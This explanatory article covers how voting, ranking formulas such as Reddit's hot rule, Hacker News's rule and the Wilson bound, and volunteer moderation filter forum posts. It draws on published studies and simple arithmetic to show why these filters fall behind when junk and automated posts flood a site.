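# Voting and community moderation against low-quality and automated posts, and where they fail at high volume

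## How voting and volunteer moderation filter a forum

In community moderation, the members of an online forum do most of the sorting. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, a ranking rule uses those votes to order the page, and a small group of volunteers removes whatever breaks the rules. Slashdot, a technology news site, developed an early version in the late 1990s. Digg and Reddit, which opened in 2004 and 2005, brought voting to the general public. The attraction is mostly cost. A forum with thousands of new posts a day can hardly pay people to read them all, but its readers judge posts for free when they vote.

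The score of a post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Karma is an account's running total of votes received, and many sites treat it as a sign of trust. Reddit's karma only approximates this total because one upvote does not add exactly one point, as Android Authority explains. A moderator is a volunteer who can remove posts and ban accounts in one community. Site staff, whom Reddit calls admins, are paid employees who enforce the rules that apply across the whole site.

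### The path of one post

Suppose someone posts a guide to fixing a dripping tap in a home-repair community on Reddit. The site consists of many thousands of such communities, called subreddits. Anyone can start one, and the founder becomes its moderator and can invite others to help, according to The Daily Dot.

Before any member sees the guide, Reddit's software scans it for spam and other breaches of site-wide policy. According to the terms-of-service report that Reddit filed with California for the first half of 2024, the system removes a suspicious post at once if confidence is high and otherwise passes it to staff for review. These checks do much of the filtering. PPC Land (2026) gives the company's own figures of 23 million views of spam prevented and 2 million inauthentic votes revoked every day. The first figure counts views, though, and a single spam post could account for thousands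 of them, so it is a poor measure of how many posts the systems catch.

The community then filters posts itself with AutoModerator, which looks for words and patterns the moderators have listed and can flag a post, hold it for review or remove it. This matching is crude. For example, a rule against the word "scam" catches both scammers and members warning about them. Moderators recently gained another option, the Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. They choose whether it only flags suspected violations or removes them. Reddit had tested the Rules Hub in over 700 communities by August and planned a wider release later in the year (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

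The guide passes and goes live, and the first readers vote on it. The forum ranks posts by both score and age. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, a 30-minute-old post ranks above an hour-old post when both have a score of 8. A post therefore needs an ever higher score to hold its place. Even an excellent guide to dripping taps will slide down the page, and one that gets no early votes may never reach most of the people who could have voted for it.

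Any reader who thinks the guide breaks a rule can also report it. Unlike a downvote, which lowers the score without alerting moderators, a report leaves the score unchanged and adds the guide to a list for moderators called the moderation queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a queue that combines user reports with items caught by AutoModerator and Reddit's site-wide spam detection. A moderator opens each item and approves it, removes it, marks it as spam or locks the comments beneath it.

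Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, 106 of whom used the moderation queue. The most prominent use was reviewing content that software had already removed, because the queue is the only place to find legitimate posts removed by mistake (false positives). Moderators therefore spend part of their time correcting errors made by tools that are meant to save them time.

Site staff will probably never look at the guide. Reddit told California that volunteers take most community moderation actions without the company's involvement, and called this the "most scalable solution" it had seen.

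### Ranking a post down and removing it

A low-ranked post stays on the community's pages, though few people see it, while a removed post no longer appears there. Slashdot relied almost entirely on ranking. Comments had scores from −1 to 5, and each reader chose the minimum score to display, so anyone who set it to −1 could read everything, including spam. In *Slashdot Moderation* (1999), the site's founder, Rob Malda, writing as CmdrTaco, used this to answer the charge of censorship, writing, "We're not technically deleting anything."

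An unfair downvote is easier to correct than an unfair removal. Later voters can cancel the downvote if they come across the post, but a removal stands until a moderator reverses it, and readers cannot object to a post they never saw. However, a low ranking does not prevent harm from a post that is dangerous even when few people see it, such as one containing a phishing link or a stranger's home address.

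Ranking also takes up time that voters could spend reading other posts, because somebody has to read each bad post to vote it down. Software that removes bad posts beforehand saves voters this time, but it also removes some acceptable posts by mistake, and moderators then have to find them.

### Low quality, spam, AI text and bots

Complaints about a forum filling up with rubbish tend to lump together four things that overlap a great deal but can each occur alone.

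| Class | What puts something in it | A case that belongs to this class alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality post | Readers gain little or nothing from it | A member types out a joke that fifteen people in the thread have already made |
| Spam | The poster pushes unwanted promotion, usually in bulk | A shop owner writes a careful, informative pitch by hand and pastes it into forty communities |
| AI-written post | A language model produced most of the text | A retired plumber with shaky English has a model draft a correct answer, checks it and posts it |
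| Automated account | Software runs the account | A labelled bot posts the live score in a football thread |

Reddit's content policy, as given in its 2024 filing, bans spam and vote manipulation across the site. It does not ban low-quality posts, so those are left to voters and each community's own rules. Reddit also asks for "authentic content" in the policy, but none of the eight rules mentions text from a language model.

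Automated accounts can be legitimate. Reddit now gives permitted ones an "App" label, which has appeared on account profiles since 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Steve Huffman, the company's chief executive, told users, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine," as quoted by Social Media Today. When Reddit decides to verify an account, it aims to "confirm there is a person behind the account", according to Huffman, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). The plumber and the shop owner with the forty pitches would both pass that check, but of the two, a ban on AI-written text would affect only the plumber.

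Forum owners worry most about hidden bots that use a language model to write worthless promotional posts. These accounts fall into all four classes, so a measure aimed at one class will catch some of them, along with people who belong to that class for innocent reasons.

### From Slashdot's juries to Reddit's communities

Slashdot began with a few dozen comments a day, and its staff deleted the annoying ones. As the site grew, they could not keep up, so Rob Malda, who ran the site, picked about 25 people who could add or subtract points from comments. When comments reached thousands a day, these moderators were overwhelmed too. Malda recruited 400 more from among those whose comments the original 25 had rated highly, but several dozen of them soon lost their access for abusing it. By September 1999 almost any regular reader was eligible to moderate, subject to many restrictions.

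Slashdot chose moderators by lottery from its eligible users. Every 30 minutes, its software counted the new comments and gave these users a proportional number of tokens. To be eligible, users had to be logged in, read the site about as often as the average member, have karma of at least zero, and not have one of the newest few thousand accounts. Those who collected enough tokens received five points to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one. Users could not rate comments and post in the same discussion. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* compares the job to jury duty.

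Slashdot's moderators could not delete anything, so in Reddit's terms they were voters with a limited number of points. An advantage of this system was that the supply of votes grew with the number of comments, as long as there were enough suitable readers and they used their points.

The site also had users review moderators' ratings, a process called metamoderation. Logged-in users whose accounts were among the oldest 92.5% marked randomly selected ratings as fair or unfair. Moderators who rated badly could lose their place in the pool.

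Digg, a revived version of which closed in 2026, used few of these controls. Any registered member could vote on any story, and stories with enough votes reached the front page. Reddit kept the open voting but split the site into communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. It controlled abuse by giving these few volunteers the power to remove posts, rather than by rationing votes as Slashdot had.

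### What the Slashdot logs revealed

In their 2004 paper *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan tested Slashdot's system on two months of logs from the summer of 2003. The logs contained 489,948 comments, 293,608 ratings and nearly 1.6 million metamoderation judgements. Conditions were favourable because the site had tuned its rules for years and its users were mostly at ease with the technology.

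The raters largely agreed with one another. Metamoderators endorsed 92% of the ratings they reviewed, though only 77% of the negative ones, and they disagreed more often than not with about 2% of raters. This is good evidence that a large community can share an idea of what makes a good comment, but weaker evidence that the idea was right, because the metamoderators came from the same community as the raters and would have shared its blind spots.

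More than 24,000 people rated comments during the two months, but only 28% of comments received any rating, and nearly half of those received just one, so about 15% of all comments received two or more. Some of the others may have had plenty of readers who didn't rate them because they thought the existing score was fine, but the logs had no record of this.

Slow rating was the more obvious weakness. A typical discussion had collected half its comments within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Many readers had probably left by then. Raters marked down bad comments much faster. Half of the comments they lowered to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes, while the median time to reach 4 was 148 minutes. This is partly because a comment that starts at 1 needs three upvotes to reach 4 but only one downvote to reach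 0. Slashdot could have raised good comments faster by giving early raters more weight, but then one rater's mistake would have counted for more.

Unfair ratings often went uncorrected. Lampe and Resnick examined ratings that at least two thirds of metamoderators had called unfair. Someone later rated the same comment in the opposite direction after 34% of the unfair upvotes and 40% of the unfair downvotes. Other raters countered 57% of the unfair downvotes on comments with a score of 4, but only 25% of those on comments at −1. Raters could hide low-scoring comments just as other readers could, so many people who might have corrected an unfair downvote did not see the comment.

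Late comments were much less likely to be rated: 59% of the first fifth of comments in a discussion received a rating, compared with 7% of the last fifth. Late comments may have been worse, and Lampe and Resnick tried to allow for this by controlling for the writer's karma, anonymity and comment length, but the gap remained. Among comments that did get rated, the first rating took a median of 22 minutes for early comments and 288 for late ones. Lampe and Resnick treat this delay as a measure of attention that does not depend on quality. That seems a little strong, since a striking comment may well attract a quicker vote, but it is hard to explain a thirteenfold difference by quality alone. They could not determine how much of the difference came from herding, in which people follow the votes already on display.

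Their answer to whether distributed moderation works was "a qualified yes". That answer applied to a site with roughly 8,000 comments a day and a screened pool of voters, almost two decades before anyone could use a language model to produce thousands of passable comments.

### Four conditions

The claim to test is that votes and volunteers can keep a forum readable at high volume as long as four things are true:

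1. Each post receives enough honest votes, and receives them while people are still reading. The votes have to come from active honest voters, real people with one account each who do vote, and most members of a forum only read.
2. Those voters can judge what they read. If a fluent but wrong answer looks as good to them as a correct one, more votes will not help.
3. Fake accounts cast few of the votes. A fake account, or Sybil, is one of several that the same party controls and presents as separate people.
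4. Moderators can clear whatever the votes and the software leave behind, including the software's own mistakes, at least as fast as it arrives. Otherwise the backlog, the pile of posts waiting for a decision, keeps growing.

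## How votes decide what readers see

Votes affect what readers see only through a ranking rule, which turns them into a place on the page. The rule determines how much each vote counts, how long its effect lasts and whether potential voters see a new post at all. Three rules are public in enough detail to work through by hand: Reddit's old rule for posts, Hacker News's rule for stories, and a statistical formula that Reddit adopted for comments in 2009.

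### Reddit's "hot" rule for posts

Reddit used to publish its source code, including the rule behind its "hot" order of posts. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the rule comes down to this:

> hot value = log₁₀(score) + submission time ÷ 45,000

Submission time here means the number of seconds from a fixed moment on 8 December 2005 to when the post appeared. Posts with higher values rank nearer the top.

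The base-10 logarithm of a post's score is 1 for a score of 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Submitting a post 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds 1 to its ranking value, so an older post needs ten times the score to tie with one submitted 12.5 hours after it. For example, a guide posted at 8 a.m. with a score of 50 ties with one posted at 8:30 p.m. that day with a score of 5. If the gap is a full day, the older post needs about 83 times the score.

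The rule favours fresh posts without using the current time. Miller (2015) explains in *Deriving the Reddit Formula* that posts do not lose value as they age. Instead, each new post starts with a higher value than the ones before it, which produces the same order as lowering the value of old posts would. This saves work because the software has to recalculate a post's value only when someone votes on it.

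Miller derived a similar rule from a simple model of readers. A reader gains one unit from a new story she likes, loses one from a new story she dislikes, and gets nothing from a story she has already seen. In this model, Reddit's constant suits people who reload the page every 5.43 hours. But Miller's rule also divides the score by the number of votes plus two, and Reddit's does not. Under Reddit's rule, a post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes ranks the same as one of the same age with 100 upvotes and no downvotes.

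### Hacker News and the pull of age

Hacker News, a technology forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, divides votes by age. Its published code ranks stories by this value:

> rank value = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

*Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) explains the constants. Subtracting 1 from the vote count starts a story at zero. Adding two hours to a story's age limits the boost for very recent stories, which could otherwise reach the top with one or two votes. Age has the larger exponent, so it always outweighs votes eventually.

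Only the order of the scores matters, and raising each score to the power 1.25 keeps that order while simplifying the formula to (votes − 1) / (age + 2)^2.25, with age in hours. A ten-hour-old story needs about 227 votes to match a one-hour-old story with 11. A story that gains votes at a steady rate peaks after 1.6 hours, whatever the rate, and then falls even though it is still gaining votes. At 100 votes an hour, it takes about 40 hours to fall below the peak score of a newer story that gets 10 an hour.

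Reddit and Hacker News penalize posts for age at different rates. Under Reddit's old rule, a post has to increase its score by 20% every hour to offset its age. A Hacker News story needs about 65% more votes in its third hour, but only 9% more in the hour after its first day. Hacker News therefore penalizes aging more than Reddit's old rule does until a post is about ten hours old, and less after that.

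The Hacker News code then multiplies the value by penalties. A post without a link keeps 40% of its value. A story with more than 20 comments and more comments than votes loses value for being controversial. For example, a story with 30 votes and 60 comments keeps 25% of its value.

Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, checked whether the live site followed the published code by recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted, and the rest ranked much lower. Shirriff concluded that the site had penalised about 20% of the stories on the front page and 38% of those on the second. One story fell from 5th place to 22nd when it reached 40 comments, apparently the threshold for the controversy penalty on the live site. Shirriff's own article about penalties was then penalised and dropped off the front page, although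 its votes would have put it fifth. Shirriff later heard that the cause was a false alarm from the software that detects organised voting.

### The Wilson bound for comments

Freshness matters less within a discussion, where readers mostly want the best replies first. Sorting replies by score favours comments that many people have seen, while sorting by the percentage of upvotes favours comments with few votes. By percentage, a comment with two upvotes and no downvotes beats one with 100 upvotes and a single downvote.

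Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, proposed a compromise based on a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample, like the answers to an opinion poll, and estimates a range for the share of all readers who would vote the comment up. It then ranks the comment by the bottom of that range, the Wilson lower bound:

> lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

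Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets the level of caution. For a 95% confidence interval, z is 1.96.

When every vote is an upvote, the formula simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²), or n ÷ (n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. It is as if each comment started with nearly four downvotes, which greatly lower the score of a comment with one real vote but barely affect a comment with a thousand. A comment with ten upvotes scores 10 ÷ 13.84, or 0.72.

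| Upvotes out of all votes | Share of upvotes | Lower bound, z = 1.96 | Lower bound, z = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.207 | 0.378 |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| 10 of 11 | 91% | 0.623 | 0.739 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.722 | 0.859 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.839 | 0.924 |

At 95% confidence, a comment with 10 upvotes out of 10 ranks below one with 90 out of 100, but a comment with 19 out of 19 ranks above it. A comment with 900 upvotes out of 1,000, whose bound is 0.88, ranks below one with 29 out of 29. This is reasonable if the 29 voters are a fair sample of the readers, but they may well not be. The first voters may be the writer's friends or paid accounts, and later voters may copy the votes they see. The formula cannot detect any of this, and more votes of the same kind only narrow its confidence interval.

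Reddit introduced the method in 2009 with a post by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, which Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes at length. In Munroe's example, a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, even though its net score is 9 and the other's is 20. If the software has ranked the first comment too high, that position soon brings it more votes, which correct the error.

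Reddit's code used a lower confidence level than the usual 95% example. A copy by amix (2016), *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, sets z at about 1.28, which corresponds to an 80% interval. With this setting, ten upvotes out of ten narrowly beat 90 out of 100, as the last column of the table shows. A good late comment can climb sooner, but so can a comment upvoted by ten of the commenter's friends.

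Munroe's self-correction works only for comments that have already risen. A comment with a single upvote starts near the bottom of a busy thread, where few people will see it. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments still tend to stay on top, which was the problem the change was supposed to solve.

### How much of this is still in use

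These formulas now account for only part of how either site ranks posts. The Hacker News FAQ still describes the basic method as dividing points by a power of a post's age, but it also lists user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights for particular accounts or sites, and moderator action. The flags and moderator actions are not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the front page exactly.

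Reddit closed its source code in 2017 and has since said almost nothing about changes to its vote system, according to Sherwood News' *reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works*. Social Media Today reported that Reddit replaced the order of the mobile app's home feed, which was based on votes, age and time spent in each community, with one personalised by machine learning.

Outsiders can still observe which posts rise and fall. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) took a snapshot of r/popular, Reddit's trending page, every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. Posts with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next snapshot, and posts with twice as many total comments had 92% higher odds. The old hot rule doesn't count comments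 or the speed of voting.

Strangely, doubling the score was associated with 48% lower odds after the model controlled for its other variables. A post with a high score but few recent votes might simply be past its peak, though Chan and colleagues suspect a factor they could not observe. Their model left most of the variation unexplained, so it gives a rough idea of what helps a post on the page but cannot recover the formula.

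### What downvotes add

Hacker News readers cannot downvote stories, so the formula treats a story with five votes the same whether a thousand people saw it and were unimpressed or twenty saw it and mostly liked it. Downvotes provide that missing information. The Wilson bound also depends on them, because without downvotes every item has only upvotes and the bound merely sorts by number of votes. This was one reason Stack Overflow doubted that the method would suit its site, where downvoting takes some reputation from the voter and so is probably rarer than on Reddit. It also worried about confusing readers by placing lower-scoring answers above higher-scoring ones.

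How much a downvote lowers a post's ranking depends on small choices in the code. In the later version of Reddit's hot rule, a score of −10 lowers a post's hot value by the equivalent of 12.5 hours of age, and +10 raises it by the same amount. Blender, the 3D-graphics project, adapted the rule for one of its own sites and made it far harsher on disliked posts. In its version, a post with three upvotes and four downvotes loses 24 points of hot value, equivalent to 300 hours of age.

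Reddit's earlier code was harsher still. It applied the minus sign to the submission time instead of the votes, and by late 2013 the time part of the formula had reached about 5,600. A new post that dropped below zero went from roughly +5,600 to −5,600, beneath every post with a positive score, however old. A score of exactly zero also wiped out the time part. Since posts start with a score of 1, one quick downvote was enough. A post that someone downvotes in its first few seconds is "more than likely completely damned", wrote a Reddit user quoted by Alfonso, in *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?*

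Two programmers called this a bug. According to Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed*, an apparent Reddit administrator replied that keeping disliked posts out of sight was intended, and that the separate "new" page listed everything by date anyway. The defence is weak when the dislike is only one person's vote. Reddit had changed the formula by the time Miller analysed it in 2015.

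Lemmy, open-source forum software modelled on Reddit, had a similar fault. Its formula gave posts with clearly negative scores a value of zero, and the routine that updated the rankings skipped anything at zero, so those posts stayed at the bottom permanently. Lemmy (2023) fixed this by keeping the value above zero.

Many sites besides Slashdot hide or fade comments that fall below a certain score. Reddit collapses them until someone clicks on them, and Hacker News fades the text. If a site hides everything below −4, a comment with 95 upvotes and 100 downvotes disappears, although nearly half the voters liked it, while one with no upvotes and four downvotes stays visible. A fixed cut-off is therefore hardest on comments that divide a large audience. It also gives the first few voters a lot of power, because five quick downvotes can hide a comment from people who would have voted it up, much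 as happened on Slashdot.

### Why the first votes count most

Under Reddit's hot rule, the vote that takes a post from a score of 1 to 2 raises its rank as much as being posted 3 hours and 46 minutes later would. The vote from 100 to 101 is worth a little over three minutes, and the one from 1,000 to 1,001 is worth less than 20 seconds. This helps hold back very popular posts, since a post at 1,000 needs another 9,000 votes to gain as much as it did from its first nine. But it also means that a handful of people can decide what happens to a new post.

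A story's position on the page then magnifies differences in votes. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* draws on several months of minute-by-minute records of the site. On average, the top story received 10.2% of all upvotes, the tenth 2.4%, and a story in 40th place on the page for new submissions 0.05%. The 40th-place story received one vote every three hours, compared with more than one a minute for the top story. Votes lift a story to where more people can vote for it, and the formula counts those extra votes the same as votes for less visible stories.

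Early luck can make a huge difference to how many votes a post gets. Social Protocols describes a story that someone submitted to Hacker News three times in two days. The first two submissions received six votes in total, and the third received 437.

### New posts need viewers to get votes

A new post needs votes to reach most readers, but few people can vote for it until it does, and many posts never get past this point. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, followed Hacker News and several Reddit communities for two weeks in 2014. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News, only 1,500 appeared in the main ranking. In Reddit's r/pics, a quarter of the pictures reached the top 100. Some of the other posts no doubt deserved to fail, but they got too few votes to tell which ones.

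*Randomize HN* (2013) uses an invented example to show how much a single vote can matter. A story is one vote short of the front page, and that vote has a 60% chance of arriving. The story gets more than 100 votes if it arrives and only two if it doesn't, though readers would have liked the story equally in both cases.

The oldest remedy is a page that lists every new post by time. It gives each post the same start and spares most readers the bad ones. But most posts on the page are poor, so few people read it, and their tastes decide what everyone else sees. Reddit also has a "rising" page for posts that are starting to do well. According to *Randomize HN*, this page was almost always empty in quiet communities, and in busy ones a post had to be successful already to appear there.

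A site can also give new posts a head start on the main page. Lemmy's documented rule adds 3 to every score before taking the logarithm, then divides by a power of age. A new post with a score of 1 ranks slightly ahead of a two-hour-old post with a score of 100. This helps readers see new posts, but on a busy site, posts that nobody has checked could fill the top of the page. Small forums that put every submission on the front page have a similar problem, and their readers may respond by downvoting most new posts.

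*Randomize HN* recommended adding a little random noise to the rankings, so that a story just short of the front page would sometimes appear there and get a fair test. Hacker News tried mixing random new stories into its front page, but its moderator, dang, called the result "a disaster" in *Show HN*. The typical submission was poor, and readers asked how such bad stories had got there. Marking the stories as new, which dang thought the site had done, did not stop the complaints. Random placement makes every visitor do some of the sorting, which is more work when the average submission is worse.

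The site has had more success choosing stories by hand. Since late 2014, moderators and a few reviewers have searched old submissions for good ones that went unnoticed and put them in a "second-chance pool". Software picks stories from the pool at random and places them low on the front page, where they either attract votes or soon drop off. Moderators also invite people to repost overlooked stories. When a reader asked in 2021 how much of the front page came from these two sources, dang counted 9 of the 30 stories. Readers see far less junk this way, but somebody has to do the searching, and a small group's taste influenced nearly a third of a page meant to be ranked by votes.

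Social Protocols would instead change the formula to divide a story's votes by the number an average story would have received in the same positions at the same times. Three votes on the new page could then count for more than thirty at the top. This would remove much of the unearned advantage of a high position, but a story that no one has seen would still have no votes to adjust. Their formula treats such a story as average until there is evidence about it.

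That evidence takes time to collect, even on the front page. In an earlier account of the pool, dang wrote that a rescued story gets "a few minutes of attention". In the Social Protocols data, an average story received a vote about every four minutes in tenth place and every 23 minutes in 40th. The rate at the bottom of the front page is somewhere in between, so an average story must often finish its trial without receiving a vote.

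## What happens when posts outnumber the votes available

Honest votes come from people with limited time, so the more posts a forum receives, the more go without votes. Votes per post, the number of votes cast divided by the number of posts submitted over the same period, is a simple measure of whether voting is keeping up. We assume for now that every voter is honest and can tell a good post from junk, to isolate the effect of volume.

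### From ten votes a post to one

Imagine a forum with 1,000 decent posts and 10,000 votes a day, an average of ten votes per post. Suppose also that each vote is equally likely to land on any post, whatever the earlier votes did. The number of votes on a post then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events:

> share of posts with exactly k votes = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

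Here m is the average number of votes per post, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (or 1 when k is zero). With an average of ten votes per post, 99.7% of posts get at least three. Three votes are weak evidence of a post's quality, but they show that a few people looked at it.

If 9,000 junk posts are added and the number of votes stays at 10,000, the average falls to one vote per post, 37% of posts get none, and only 8% get three or more. About 9,000 of the votes go to junk. Of the 1,000 decent posts, the number that get at least three votes falls from 997 to about 80.

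| Posts sharing 10,000 votes | Votes per post | Posts with no votes | Posts with three or more | Decent posts (of 1,000) with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 99.7% | 997 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 87.5% | 875 |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 45.6% | 456 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 8.0% | 80 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1.4% | 14 |

When junk first doubles the number of posts, seven in eight decent posts still get at least three votes, so users of a forum with votes to spare might hardly notice. When the number of posts doubles again, fewer than half do. With 10,000 posts, the forum would need 100,000 votes to restore its original ratio of votes to posts, and about 27,000 for half the posts to get at least three votes each.

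### Real votes are far from random

Voters leave far more posts without votes than chance would. Richard Mills, a doctoral researcher at Lancaster University, obtained Reddit's server records for March 2009, when members submitted 352,902 posts and cast 3,446,522 votes. Excluding the automatic vote that each post starts with, posts averaged about 8.8 votes, but 167,688 of them (47.5%) received none. If the votes had been spread at random, about 55 posts would have received none.

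The top 7.8% of posts received 80% of the votes, leaving the other 92% with an average of about one vote each besides the automatic one. Most posts on Reddit were therefore already as short of votes as those in the hypothetical forum after its flood of junk, even though the site-wide average seemed adequate.

Mills also gives totals for individual communities, which allow a comparison:

| Community, March 2009 | Posts | Votes per post, without the automatic one | Posts with only the automatic vote |
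|---|---|---|---|
| r/reddit.com | 150,041 | 2.4 | 70% |
| r/technology | 11,875 | 10.7 | 53% |
| r/worldnews | 10,834 | 12.0 | 51% |
| r/politics | 16,627 | 17.2 | 14% |
| r/pics | 16,511 | 18.1 | 35% |
| r/programming | 4,273 | 30.1 | 14% |

Communities with more votes per post generally had a smaller share of posts with no votes, but the average is only a rough guide. r/pics had slightly more votes per post than r/politics, yet more than twice the share of its posts got none. In r/reddit.com, a general community that predated subreddits, 70% of posts got no votes, compared with about 9% if votes had been spread at random. People probably saw some of those posts and skipped them because they were dull, but Mills thought it more likely that many went unseen.

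The pattern lasted as the site grew. In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, Olson (2015) collected every post from August 2014 and found that about 52% ended with a score of 1 or less. "Ignored" is a little too strong, because the group includes posts that people read and voted down. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) sampled 93,019 Reddit posts for a voting experiment, and the final scores were just as lopsided. Leaving out the top 1% cut the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetrical distribution, from 11.2 to 6.5.

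The Poisson example is therefore too optimistic about new posts. Most votes go to posts that are already popular, so large numbers of junk posts compete with good new posts for the small share left.

### Few readers vote, and fewer look at new posts

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 registered Reddit users for a year. About half of them voted in less than 1% of their interactions. The participants had volunteered for a study of Reddit, so they were probably keener than the average member, and people without accounts cannot vote at all.

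Most of these votes did not help sort posts, because the participants voted on comments more than four times as often as on posts. They changed the order of a page in only 3% of page loads, and 68% of those changes were to "new", so they switched to "new" in about one page load in fifty. Some people may have gone to the new page directly.

The participants also voted quickly. They had opened neither the content nor the comments of 73% of the 41,540 posts they voted on. A headline or thumbnail is sometimes enough to judge a post by, but some of the available votes are snap judgements. Voters who opened everything first would presumably get through fewer posts.

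How long a post takes to judge matters too. Mills compared r/worldnews with r/funny over five and a half weeks in 2012. r/funny had 13 times as many posts, but the upvote rate for a post on the first page of its new listing was about 33 times higher. At those rates of posting, 25 newer posts would push a joke off that page in about 11 minutes, after it had collected around three upvotes. A news story would stay for nearly two and a half hours and collect one or two. These estimates are rough because Reddit was distorting its displayed vote counts to confuse voting bots.

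Mills suggests that people enjoy looking through jokes, while reading ten articles about the same event can feel "a little too much like work". If so, a forum for long guides or detailed questions will run short of votes well before a picture forum with the same number of readers.

### Popular links that Reddit first overlooked

A post without votes may be bad, so showing that voters miss good posts requires some other evidence of quality. Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech used reposts. Nieman Lab reported that his students had complained that links they shared on Reddit got little attention, then became popular when somebody else posted them. Gilbert took links that had become popular and looked for earlier submissions by other users. His 2013 study found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of them the first time. Olson points out that the study covered only r/pics, so the figure may not hold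 for the whole site.

The 52% figure covers only links that eventually succeeded, so it can't be used alone to work out the share of good links that never did. That share also depends on how often people try again. Suppose a good link has the same chance of success on each try. If people repost it until it succeeds, that chance works out to 48%, and no good link is lost. If they give up after three tries, the chance is about 35%, and 28% of good links never succeed.

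Not every first failure was a mistake. The second person may have posted at a better time, chosen a more suitable community or written a better title. Most reposts had new titles, but these usually kept most of the original words, so Gilbert thought that any effect of the title must be subtle. In other cases, the first post failed because the filter was working. Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, told Nieman Lab that a link posted by a bot rarely gets far until a human reposts it, and that some political communities filter out biased titles.

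Stoddard used 2014 records from Hacker News and Reddit to study whether the most popular posts are also the best. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the same number of people saw each article and none of them could see the existing votes. This score can't be observed directly, so Stoddard estimated it from the votes each article gained every ten minutes, allowing for its position on the page, its age and, in most cases, its current score. The method gave good estimates when Stoddard tested it on an earlier song-download experiment in which one group of listeners had seen the songs in random order.

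Estimated quality and final score agreed fairly well. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. Mediocre articles rarely became very popular, and very good ones rarely ended with low scores.

However, the study left out posts that got too little attention to measure, including most of the stories submitted to Hacker News. The median article in the data had 21 votes on Hacker News and 38 on Reddit, far more than most posts get. The two studies are therefore compatible, because votes did quite well at sorting the posts that people noticed, but many good posts went unnoticed.

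Whether people noticed a post depended partly on luck. Stoddard studied stories that entered Hacker News's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The stories were nearly equal then, and the page each started on depended mainly on what else was in the ranking. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

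Reposting partly fixes this. Stoddard traced 61,110 YouTube videos that people submitted to r/videos in 2012, for a total of 91,841 submissions including reposts. Of the videos that had over a million YouTube views and became popular on Reddit, 59% did so on their first submission and the other 41% only after being reposted. But reposts also add to the number of posts that need votes, and they made up a third of all the submissions. Reposting also works best for things that many people have already found elsewhere, since nobody else is likely to repost one member's question about a dripping tap.

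### Junk that nobody sees

Junk that gets no upvotes stays on the new page, where most people never go, so a forum could receive any amount of it without spoiling the front page. Martin made a version of this argument to Nieman Lab. He said that Reddit exists for its readers, that they lose little if a link succeeds only on its third try, and that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem."

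The arithmetic partly supports this. In the invented forum, about 80 decent posts still get three upvotes after the flood, more than enough to fill a front page of 30. Voters who can recognise junk downvote it, so none of it appears there. Casual readers might not notice any change.

If votes land at random, only two or three of the 30 best posts of the day get three votes, so most of the front page goes to decent posts that got lucky. Mills had the same doubt about r/reddit.com, where voting seemed to pick good posts but probably not the best ones. Missing the best posts may not matter much when people want amusing links, but it does when one of those posts is the only correct answer to a question. The people who wrote the other 920 decent posts lose the most, because they get little or no response.

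The flood also makes the new page worse for the people who read it. Every post there used to be decent, but now nine in ten are junk. These readers are volunteers, and some will stop. If half the votes disappear with them, the average falls to 0.5 votes per post and only 14 decent posts get three votes. The front page has 30 places, so posts with only one or two votes have to fill the rest, which can let junk through.

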